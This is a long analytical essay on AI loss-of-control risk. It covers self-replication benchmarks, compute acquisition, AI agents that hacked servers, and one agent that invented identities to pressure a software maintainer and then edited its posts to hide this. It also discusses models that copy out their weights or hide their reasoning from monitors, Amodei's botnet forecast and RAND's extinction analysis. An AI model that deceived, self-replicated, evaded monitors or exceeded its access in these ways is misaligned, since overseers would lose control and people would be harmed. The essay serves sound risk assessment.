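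ROME is therefore good evidence that an agent can divert compute without being instructed to, but it does little to show that acquiring compute was its goal. Diverting the compute also took little skill, because the developers had already given ROME access to the processors. To get more compute than its developers provided, an AI could break into machines, rent them or get people to hand them over.

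### Breaking into machines

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 86 tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself. The tests cover obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights, getting the copy to run on new machines and keeping it there. The five models tested could rent cloud machines, write programs that spread by themselves and get weights past simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial and cloud companies run on new customers, and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves.

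According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the RepliBench evaluations, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. The models were still better at obtaining money and compute than at keeping access to compute. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing.

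In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the safety group Palisade Research told models to break into a server, copy an AI onto it and get the copy running. The Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. The commercial models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy | Share of runs, leaving out refusals |
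|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | 9 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 16 of 59 | 33% |

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy attacked the next machine. The whole sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

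When each copy had to launch the next attack itself, about 6 per cent of runs produced a working copy. By a rough calculation, if every copy tried once an hour, the number of copies would grow by 6 per cent an hour, and one copy would become 1,000 in about five days. This worries people because companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a figure cited by Air and colleagues.

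The calculation's least realistic assumption is an endless supply of suitable victims. Every target in the experiment had a single, easy flaw, no defensive software and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The researchers also gave the model the target's address. A real target would also need powerful processors, which few servers reachable from the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks the results would look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

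The agents that attacked Hugging Face two months later had to find their own way in, and the company had security staff. So O'Reilly's objection applies to the Palisade experiment but is less reassuring in general. But as far as the published accounts show, those agents never tried to set up copies of themselves on the servers they had taken.

By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no model try to replicate without being told to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. A model can therefore try to copy itself when it has a strong reason to escape, though in this experiment the researchers supplied that reason.

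Developers now give autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules than they once did. Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then demoted it, and in 2026 removed it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up a release. Those decisions are harder to defend now that the success rate has risen above 6 per cent.

### Renting machines with earned or stolen money

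An AI with money could rent computing power instead of breaking into other people's systems. Two Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, are enough to run Qwen3.5-122B. Air and colleagues put the price of renting them at $5 to $8 an hour, which comes to between $44,000 and $70,000 a year.

Trials in which AI runs a small business give some idea of whether a model could earn that much. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that in the first phase, in 2025, Claudius lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for almost nothing. The second phase, with newer models and better tools, made a profit. Anthropic found that Claudius had become much better at finding goods, setting prices and completing sales,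 but that staff who tried could still exploit its eagerness to please. In this shop people manipulated the AI, which is the reverse of what happens in takeover scenarios.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a longer, simulated test in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end. Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, calculated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000, and the best models of late 2025 fell well short. Even $63,000 would only about cover a year's rent on the two H100s. The comparison is loose, since a vending machine is a poor business and an AI could do paid programming work instead. But it suggests that a model relying on honest earnings could rent little computing power at first.

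An AI running a company might not stay honest. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that several Claude models behaved deceptively and sought power in a business simulation. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better, but Claude Fable 5 partly returned to this behaviour, and Andon Labs found that models tended to rationalise what they were doing. The result shows that a goal as ordinary as a healthy bank balance can bring out this behaviour, but it does not show how a model would run a real company, because a model may behave worse when it thinks it is playing a game.

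An AI that could steal money would not need a business to earn it, and people already commit frauds with AI, which shows that it can help with the theft. Companies are also making it easier for agents to spend money. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect agents to financial services. It found that during the first half of 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents make transfers and trades rather than just look up information. The identity checks that models failed to pass in the first RepliBench tests remain an obstacle, though a person could get an AI past them by opening an account in their own name.

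### Getting people to hand machines over

The best evidence on whether an AI would pressure someone into giving it access comes from the cybersecurity test in which a model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the test, in which seven models were given open internet access, with some safety filters switched off, and tried to solve a hacking challenge. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

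In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it considers several of the cases close to success because the outcome depended on people being alert.

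The agent was trying to get the solution to its challenge, and nobody yet knows how far it understood that the people were real. A faulty instruction had led some agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed. Newer models have not obviously improved. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

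In most cases an AI would not need to trick or persuade anyone to get computing power, because people give it to agents so that they can work. ROME's developers supplied its processors, and OpenAI supplied the machines from which its agents launched their attack. An agent that runs on a company's servers starts with access that an outside hacker doesn't have.

### One copy, a thousand copies and a data centre

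Whether anyone would notice depends largely on scale. Developers do not publish the size of their best models, so this estimate assumes a frontier model ten times as large as Qwen3.5-122B, whose 122 billion weights take up about 119 gigabytes. The larger model's weights would take up about 1,190 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 15 chips, and 16 would leave a little memory for running the model. A real frontier model might need several times as many.

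Air and colleagues' figures imply a rental price of $2.50 to $4 per H100 per hour. In *Colossus 2*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the Memphis data centre of that name has the computing capacity of 1,112,000 H100s and 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. This is 0.85 kilowatts of electricity for the equivalent of one H100. Actual H100s are older than the chips at Colossus 2 and would draw more.

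| | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Rent per hour | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | $5–8 | 1.7 kW |
| One copy of the assumed frontier model | 16 | $40–64 | 14 kW |
| 1,000 copies of it | 16,000 | $40,000–64,000 | 14 MW |
| All of Colossus 2 (about 69,500 copies) | 1,112,000 | $2.8–4.4 million | 946 MW |

One copy of the model could easily go unnoticed. Renting the hardware to run it would cost $350,000 to $560,000 a year, which is a lot for a vending business but little for a company that already spends heavily on cloud computing. Its power draw would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in any data centre's use. A server running one copy can also handle many conversations at once, so a thousand agents would need far fewer than a thousand copies.

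Running a thousand copies would cost about $1 million to $1.5 million a day. No cloud provider would overlook an unpaid bill of that size for long. If an AI instead stole small amounts of capacity from many owners, each might lose only a server or two, but the AI would need to find a thousand or more poorly defended machines with the right chips. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that current large models are so big that their covert spread would be easy to detect.

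Hintze's argument is persuasive for the open internet but less so for a data centre built for AI. Sixteen thousand chips are only 1.4 per cent of Colossus 2. Where thousands of legitimate copies of a model run all day, extra copies might look like ordinary work, and the people best placed to notice them would be those who assign the chips. ROME's mining went on in such a setting until its network traffic revealed it, but an AI that kept its traffic inside the building would not be detected that way.

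Nobody could hide the construction or removal of a whole site. Epoch AI tracks the Colossus 2 data center by satellite, and its *Satellite Explorer* checked the owner's figures for an expansion against the cooling equipment and turbines visible there in June 2026. Colossus 2 can draw more power than San Diego uses on average, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts at about 800 megawatts. By November, an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle was even larger, at about 1,037 megawatts. An AI that took over such a site would have to do so while its owners and customers were watching, though satellite images can show only that the site is running and cannot reveal whose work it is doing.

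The number of chips a hidden AI would need is also falling. *Small models, big threats* (2026) reports that the model size needed for competitive benchmark scores fell more than tenfold in a year. If that continued, two chips would soon do what takes 16 in the table. But defenders would also have better models by then, so an AI small enough to hide would usually be weaker than the systems looking for it.

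A stolen server or two would not be enough to train a stronger successor. Hintze trained a new language model on the output of one of the smallest ready-trained ones. Even at that size, training takes billions of words or word fragments and days of processor time, and the new model acquired only part of the original's knowledge. Copying a model's file is exact and takes little computing power, so an AI with a small amount of stolen compute could copy itself. To improve itself by training, it would need computing power on a scale that is much harder to conceal.

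### Electricity and the off switch

An AI that takes over a server also gets the electricity that runs it, so it doesn't need to attack the grid. ROME's mining, for example, ran on Alibaba's power. An intruder who gains control of a substation can cut off people's electricity but can't take it for use elsewhere, and a blackout might shut down the AI's own machines. The grid matters to a takeover mainly because an AI could use it to threaten people, and people could use it to stop an AI.

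A data centre's operator can shut it down most easily, because its staff control the servers and electrical equipment on site. The local utility can disconnect the site from outside, and grid operators can order utilities to reduce demand in an emergency. Colgan and colleagues found that US officials trying to force a shutdown would face delays and unsettled law. If a data centre can run on its own gas turbines, someone must stop the turbines or their gas supply as well as disconnect it from the grid. The owner of Colossus 2, for example, installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI calculated in June that the site could produce enough power for about 900 megawatts of computing equipment.

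Grid controls are only partly separate from the internet. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, requires operators to keep important control systems behind a guarded electronic boundary. Operators allow some remote access because engineers and suppliers need it, but anyone who logs in remotely to the more important systems must go through an intermediate computer and give more than one proof of identity. Most local distribution networks fall outside these standards.

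In December 2015, human hackers got from the office computers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies into the control systems and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored the supply within hours, largely by operating switches by hand. The attack shows that intruders can reach the control systems through office computers, but also that controlling the software does not give them control of the equipment for long while people can still reach it.

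### Why holding is harder than taking

The same difficulty applies to computing power. In replication tests, models have been weakest at keeping their access, and the incidents of 2026 fit that pattern. OpenAI's agents lost access to Hugging Face's servers within about two days of gaining it. AISI's agents began behaving in unsanctioned ways on 25 July and nobody noticed for three days, but AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

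An AI that seized computers would have to keep replacing the ones it lost. Suppose it has copies on 1,000 stolen machines, and half of the owners find and remove their copy within ten days, in line with the median that Air and colleagues cite. If the remaining copies keep disappearing at the same rate, 500 are left after ten days, 250 after twenty and about one after a hundred. To stay at 1,000, the AI would have to break into nearly 70 new machines every day, which would get harder as it used up the easiest targets. People would also eventually have to repair the chips.

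Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and one of Air's co-authors, expects the balance to shift. He told The Guardian, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that a rogue AI may soon be able to copy itself to thousands of computers and so become impossible to shut down. Air and colleagues point out that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, that each one can look different to a defender, and that companies that use AI routinely move large model files. The argument's strongest point is that a partial clean-up achieves little while copies can still spread, because any survivor can start again. But the argument depends on a steady supply of vulnerable machines, and defenders would presumably fix a flaw much faster once thousands of companies had found the same intruder. A careful AI might do better with a few copies, which need few resources and are hard to find, than with a thousand.

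### Sauvik Das and the shortage of compute

Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on AI and cybersecurity, doubts that AI will become capable enough for any of this. In ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), he says of existential risk, "I haven't yet seen a compelling argument of how it could materially happen." He argues that the main limit on models is a lack of compute. Because demand for chips and data centres exceeds supply, he doubts that the leading companies have what they need to build a dramatically better model.

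Capacity has grown very fast despite the shortage that Das correctly describes. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly more than tripling each year. The leading site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Colossus 2 had about eleven times that in August 2026, and Epoch AI projects 1,824,000 for early 2027. The single-site record helps show how large a training run a company can carry out in one place, but it does not measure the world's total supply, which is what Das is discussing.

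There are signs that supply is falling behind plans. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. Epoch's estimate for August was about a fifth lower, and the site's power capacity had not risen by November. Such delays slow the growth of compute by months, and would support Das's conclusion only if they became much longer.

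The compute needed for a given ability is also falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more people can afford to train a model of a given standard, and those who already could afford it can train a better one. Capability could therefore keep rising for a while even if nobody built another data centre, though it is uncertain for how long, because researchers also need compute to find the improvements.

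Das's argument is best understood as a claim about how fast AI could advance. Scarce compute makes a sudden jump to superintelligence less likely, since even an AI with a method for improving itself would have to wait for chips or take them from someone. The argument is less reassuring about abilities that models already have, because the models that broke into Hugging Face and pressured a software maintainer had already been trained with the compute available.

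When chips are scarce and customers are waiting for them, an owner has more reason to find out why some are missing, so the 16,000 that a thousand copies of an AI would need become harder to hide. But a shortage also makes compute more valuable to steal, and a developer short of chips may be tempted to let an AI agent allocate them.

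## Dario Amodei's forecast that AI agents could take over the internet

Das expects a shortage of chips to hold AI back, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks it is advancing too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on the whole industry to slow down. The essay appeared on 12 September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

### The claim and its conditions

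The essay's one-sentence forecast about the internet concerns a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, just as misaligned (inclined to act against its developers' intentions) but more capable. Amodei worries that, within six months to a year, such a swarm "could be capable" of seizing control of the whole internet by means of a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that obey one controller. Counting from publication, that window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. He thinks this botnet might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that later ones could cause more if AI grows more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

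Amodei's forecast is more cautious than it sounded in the news. He writes that a swarm could have the ability to take over the internet, but he does not say that it will use that ability, and he gives no probability. The headline of Franzen (2026), *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, omits the condition that the swarm must be more capable than July's, although the article includes it. Veiga adds the condition "unless companies devoted more time" to safeguards, which is a fair reading because the forecast would not cover agents that developers had aligned better.

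Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. First, he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, a process known in the field as recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face attack. He accepts that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could have caused a catastrophe. He also points to similar, less severe incidents at other companies, including his own.

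### Which premises rest on measurements

The forecast needs several things to be true at once, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Premise | Main support |
|---|---|
| Agents will become much more capable within a year | Measurement |
| AI's contribution to AI research will keep progress fast | Partly measurement, mostly judgement |
| Agents will remain as misaligned as those of July | Judgement, informed by incidents at several companies |
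| A more capable swarm could infect computers across the internet | Judgement |
| Defenders could not remove it | Judgement |
| Damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars | Judgement |

The best measurement came out after the essay. METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), tracks the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models have reached up to 27 hours. Over a year, the growth would be

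2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10,

which would turn 27 hours into about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. Over six months it would be a little more than threefold. The older trend, a doubling every seven months, would give only about 3.3 times in a whole year. Amodei's premise therefore depends a good deal on the recent acceleration lasting. More than a thousand of the industry's own employees hedged on this in July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them wrote that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress, though they saw a real risk that it would outrun human control.

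Time horizons are also an indirect measure of the danger, because they show how well an agent completes tasks with checkable answers when nobody is trying to remove it from the network.

The internet is vastly larger than the 41 servers at Hugging Face, but an attacker does not need proportionally more skill to build a larger botnet. One flaw in widely used software can expose millions of computers, and a program that exploits it can spread on its own. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows machines from late 2008, although Microsoft had already published a fix. Since July's agents found flaws that the software's makers did not know about, it is quite plausible that AI agents could build a large botnet.

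A botnet also avoids the main obstacle to self-replication, the shortage of servers with suitable chips. The hijacked machines only have to carry out commands, so they can be ordinary computers or even home routers, while the agents run somewhere else. But if the agents run on their developer's computers, as they did in July, the developer can stop them, leaving nothing to direct the botnet.

The word "persistent" is harder to justify. Many machines stayed infected with Conficker for years, but a group of companies and researchers largely cut them off from their controllers by taking over the internet addresses the machines would contact for instructions. An AI swarm could switch to new methods faster than Conficker's creators did, but defenders would also have AI, and nobody has measured which side would gain more from it.

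It is also uncertain whether agents would have a motive to take over the internet. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and a swarm with a similar aim might break into many companies to look for answers but have no use for millions of home computers. Amodei's forecast is about capability, so this doesn't contradict it, but it does make an actual takeover less likely than the ability to carry one out.

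### A three-step plan to slow down

Amodei does not want to halt training. He wants companies to take long enough over each advance to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic has committed itself to this step alone.
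2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because the law makes it difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and verifiable.

Amodei argues that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study how this behaviour arises and how to prevent it.

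The plan does not fit the forecast well. If the danger could arrive by March 2027, only the plan's first step could plausibly be working in time, and evaluators who observe and report do not slow anything down by themselves. Evaluators might still have made a difference in July, when OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks and let the work continue.

### What changed since January

Eight months earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) had opposed slowing down. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped. He described humanity as entering a turbulent rite of passage, but expected it to come through. He also warned against "doomerism", in which he included quasi-religious thinking about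 AI risk as well as the belief that doom is inevitable. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists his remedies for AI that pursues its own goals as a constitution (a written statement of how a model should behave), transparency, diagnosis, monitoring and legislation.

Amodei's timing changed much less than his remedy. In January 2026 he expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). He meant AI more skilled than the most capable people, able to do anything online that a remote worker can and to carry out tasks lasting days or weeks. A year or two from then is January 2027 to January 2028, which includes the whole September window. In the later essay he therefore hardly brings the danger forward, but he names a particular harm and drops the claim that nobody can slow the technology.

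His two new reasons explain why he thinks a slowdown is more urgent, but they don't address his main objection in January, which was that authoritarian countries would not cooperate. He seems to have decided that an uncertain attempt is better than none, and he thinks the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing.

### Warnings from inside the companies

The essay followed a week of unusually blunt statements. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as writing that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed and put the probability above 10 per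 cent within the next decade. He said the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that senior employees are generally the most worried.

Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, suggested that the danger could come sooner. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

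Some of these predictions concern different events. Hubinger's figure is a 10 per cent chance of extinction over ten years, or about 1 per cent a year if spread evenly, so someone could accept it and still think a takeover of the internet by September 2027 very unlikely. Christiano's statement is closer to Amodei's forecast, but "meaningful" could mean 2 per cent or 30 per cent.

Reports from November bear more directly on the premises. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They describe unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several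 employees fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check which tests they mean. Public evidence supports their claim about capability, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their claim about control is more important and harder to assess. According to Mills, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for human monitors. OpenAI's main new safeguard since July is to monitor what models write as they reason, which would fail in those cases.

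OpenAI replied that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Some insiders favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The July attack supports this, because it began in OpenAI's internal tests.

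### The International AI Safety Report

In the International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. From evidence published before December 2025, they concluded that AI systems at the time were not capable of this. Agents consistently failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to surprises. Models had disabled oversight mechanisms in simulations, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. For loss of control to occur, AI would have to combine many such abilities over long periods in the real world.

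This judgement is consistent with Amodei's forecast, because he is describing systems that might exist 15 to 21 months after the report's evidence ended. Some of the report's reasons now look weaker, though, because July's agents worked together for days and adapted when one approach failed. Its doubts about persistence are better supported, since the agents soon lost access to Hugging Face's servers.

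As of early December 2026, no update to the report seems to have changed its conclusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, repeats that capabilities remain insufficient, but it cites the report for this, so it is not independent support.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, took a more worried view after examining the Hugging Face attack. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. The panel uses a weaker definition of loss of control, which is met once people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI. That helps explain how Yoshua Bengio could chair the February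 report and co-chair this panel without contradicting himself. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control. Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complained that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, "yet offer no convincing technical solutions".

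*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, scored studies by how well they measure what they are supposed to measure. It found emerging support for strategic deception and for reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a loophole. It rated the evidence that models know when they are being tested as highly contested, whereas Bengio and colleagues had treated this as something models regularly do. Overall, the review found loss of control only weakly plausible, which it attributed to immature tests rather than low risk.

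### Vague warnings and interested parties

Axios concedes, even in a sympathetic account, that the insiders' warnings are vague and impossible to validate, which is a fair criticism of most of them. Outsiders cannot check next year whether an estimate of extinction within a decade is right, and they have no way to check a claim about an unnamed model in an unnamed test. Amodei's forecast is easier to check because it names a harm and a date, although the wording "could be capable" means it would not be proved wrong if nothing happened.

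Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of using such warnings to raise their valuations, by exaggerating how powerful their products are, and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because banks listen to their supervisors for fear of serious government penalties.

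The plan's second step attracts the most suspicion. Competitors that agreed on how fast to improve their products might break antitrust law, and their agreement would tend to keep the leading company ahead. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

One reply is that many of the warnings went against the interests of the people who made them or their companies. Coxon gave up his job, and employees who accuse their own executives of choosing profit over safety are bad publicity for their companies. AI shares also fell during the September warnings. Another reply is that people outside the companies share the concern. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the UN panel is independent of the industry.

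The commercial objection applies to only some parts of Amodei's argument. Readers can accept METR's measurements and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack without trusting Anthropic. But they have to take Amodei's word that defenders could not remove a botnet, and his company benefits if people think its technology is that powerful. The objection is stronger still against the plan. Karpf's point holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere executive can also favour rules that suit the company. Someone could reasonably believe the forecast and still want a government, rather than the leading companies, to set the limits.

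### Whether doom distracts from present harms

*Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), in The Intercept, argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with the damage AI already does, including through data centres and military AI. Lennard finds the timing suspicious, because the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball), in Prospect, similarly argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best.

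Lennard's examples suggest that the distraction has been limited so far, since opposition to data centres grew during years of warnings about extinction. A botnet would be a larger version of a harm that already exists, so evaluators who caught misbehaving agents early would protect companies like Hugging Face now, whether or not anything worse happened. But Amodei's plan does nothing for people who live beside a data centre, and Lennard's criticism would be fair if governments adopted it as their whole policy on AI.

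Ball's complaint about expertise partly applies to the forecast. Anthropic's staff know better than almost anyone what unreleased models can do. But half the forecast depends on how quickly network operators, software makers and security teams would respond to a botnet, and Anthropic's staff have no such advantage in judging that.

### How to judge the forecast in September 2027

No attacker will ever control every computer on the internet, so a fair test of Amodei's forecast needs a lower bar, and the thresholds below are generous to him. Millions of hijacked machines would match Conficker. The hundreds of billions of dollars in damage he mentions would be much harder to reach. A White House assessment put the cost of NotPetya, destructive Russian malware released in 2017, at about $10 billion, so the damage would have to be at least twenty times greater.

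| By 12 September 2027 | Verdict on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Agents acting without orders hold millions of machines for weeks and do more than $100 billion of damage | Clearly true |
| Criminals or a state direct AI agents to do the same | Right about capability, but no evidence about misalignment |
| Independent tests on realistic, defended networks show that a swarm could do it | True as worded |
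| The same tests, on the strongest unreleased models, show that swarms cannot spread widely or soon lose their machines | False |
| Developers slow down or make agents much safer, and nothing happens | Untested, because its conditions did not hold |
| Progress continues, nothing happens and nobody runs such tests | Undecided, with some evidence against it |

The last outcome may well be the most likely. A year without an incident would be only weak evidence against the forecast, because AI agents could have the ability without anyone seeing them use it. Embedded evaluators could reduce the uncertainty if companies let them test unreleased models in this way and publish the results.

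People would probably argue most over a mid-sized event. If agents held 10,000 machines for a week, that would be far worse than what happened in July but far short of taking over the internet. Amodei could call it the start of what he feared, while a sceptic could point out that defenders had won again. It would be more informative to know whether defenders drove the agents out or the developer switched them off.

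## Two sceptical analyses: RAND and "AI as Normal Technology"

Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable swarm of agents could overcome whatever people put in its way. Two detailed analyses published in spring 2025 argued that this would be much harder than it sounds. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, examines whether an AI could kill everyone. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, considers whether AI would gain enough power to threaten people on that scale. Both were published before the attack on Hugging Face and most of the persuasion experiments, so there is now some evidence to check them against.

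### RAND's three scenarios

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, found nuclear war and pandemics more tangible worries than AI. He published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with an engineer and a mathematician in May 2025. Their hypothesis was that AI is not conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they reasoned people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all. The team then looked for a scenario that would prove the hypothesis wrong.

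They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived to start again. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. They also avoided estimating a probability. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent, but the team doubted that such figures help anyone make policy.

The team concluded that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI launched every warhead held by the nine nuclear-armed countries, more than 12,000 in total. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

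Vermeer and colleagues worried more about engineered disease. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors out of 8 billion, an AI would have to kill all but one person in every two million. They still judged engineered disease a plausible extinction threat, because a combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find another way to reach them.

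The team found that people could survive an acceleration of ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. A much more extreme and deliberate change to the climate could in principle leave nowhere habitable, but to cause it, an AI would have to organise industrial production on a huge scale and keep international monitors from noticing.

### What an AI would need

According to Vermeer, none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The team identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction, and concluded that an attempt would fail if any of them was missing. The table compares them with the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

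| Requirement | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | None. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | None. Agents have taken over servers, but not factories or weapons |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing | Partial. Models out-persuade experts when little is at stake, and an agent used false identities on a software maintainer, who refused |
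| The ability to keep going without human maintainers | None. People still repair the chips and run the power stations |

Hiding matters especially in the climate scenario, because production would take a long time. The Sociable's summary of the report lists concealment of intent among the minimum capabilities for that case.

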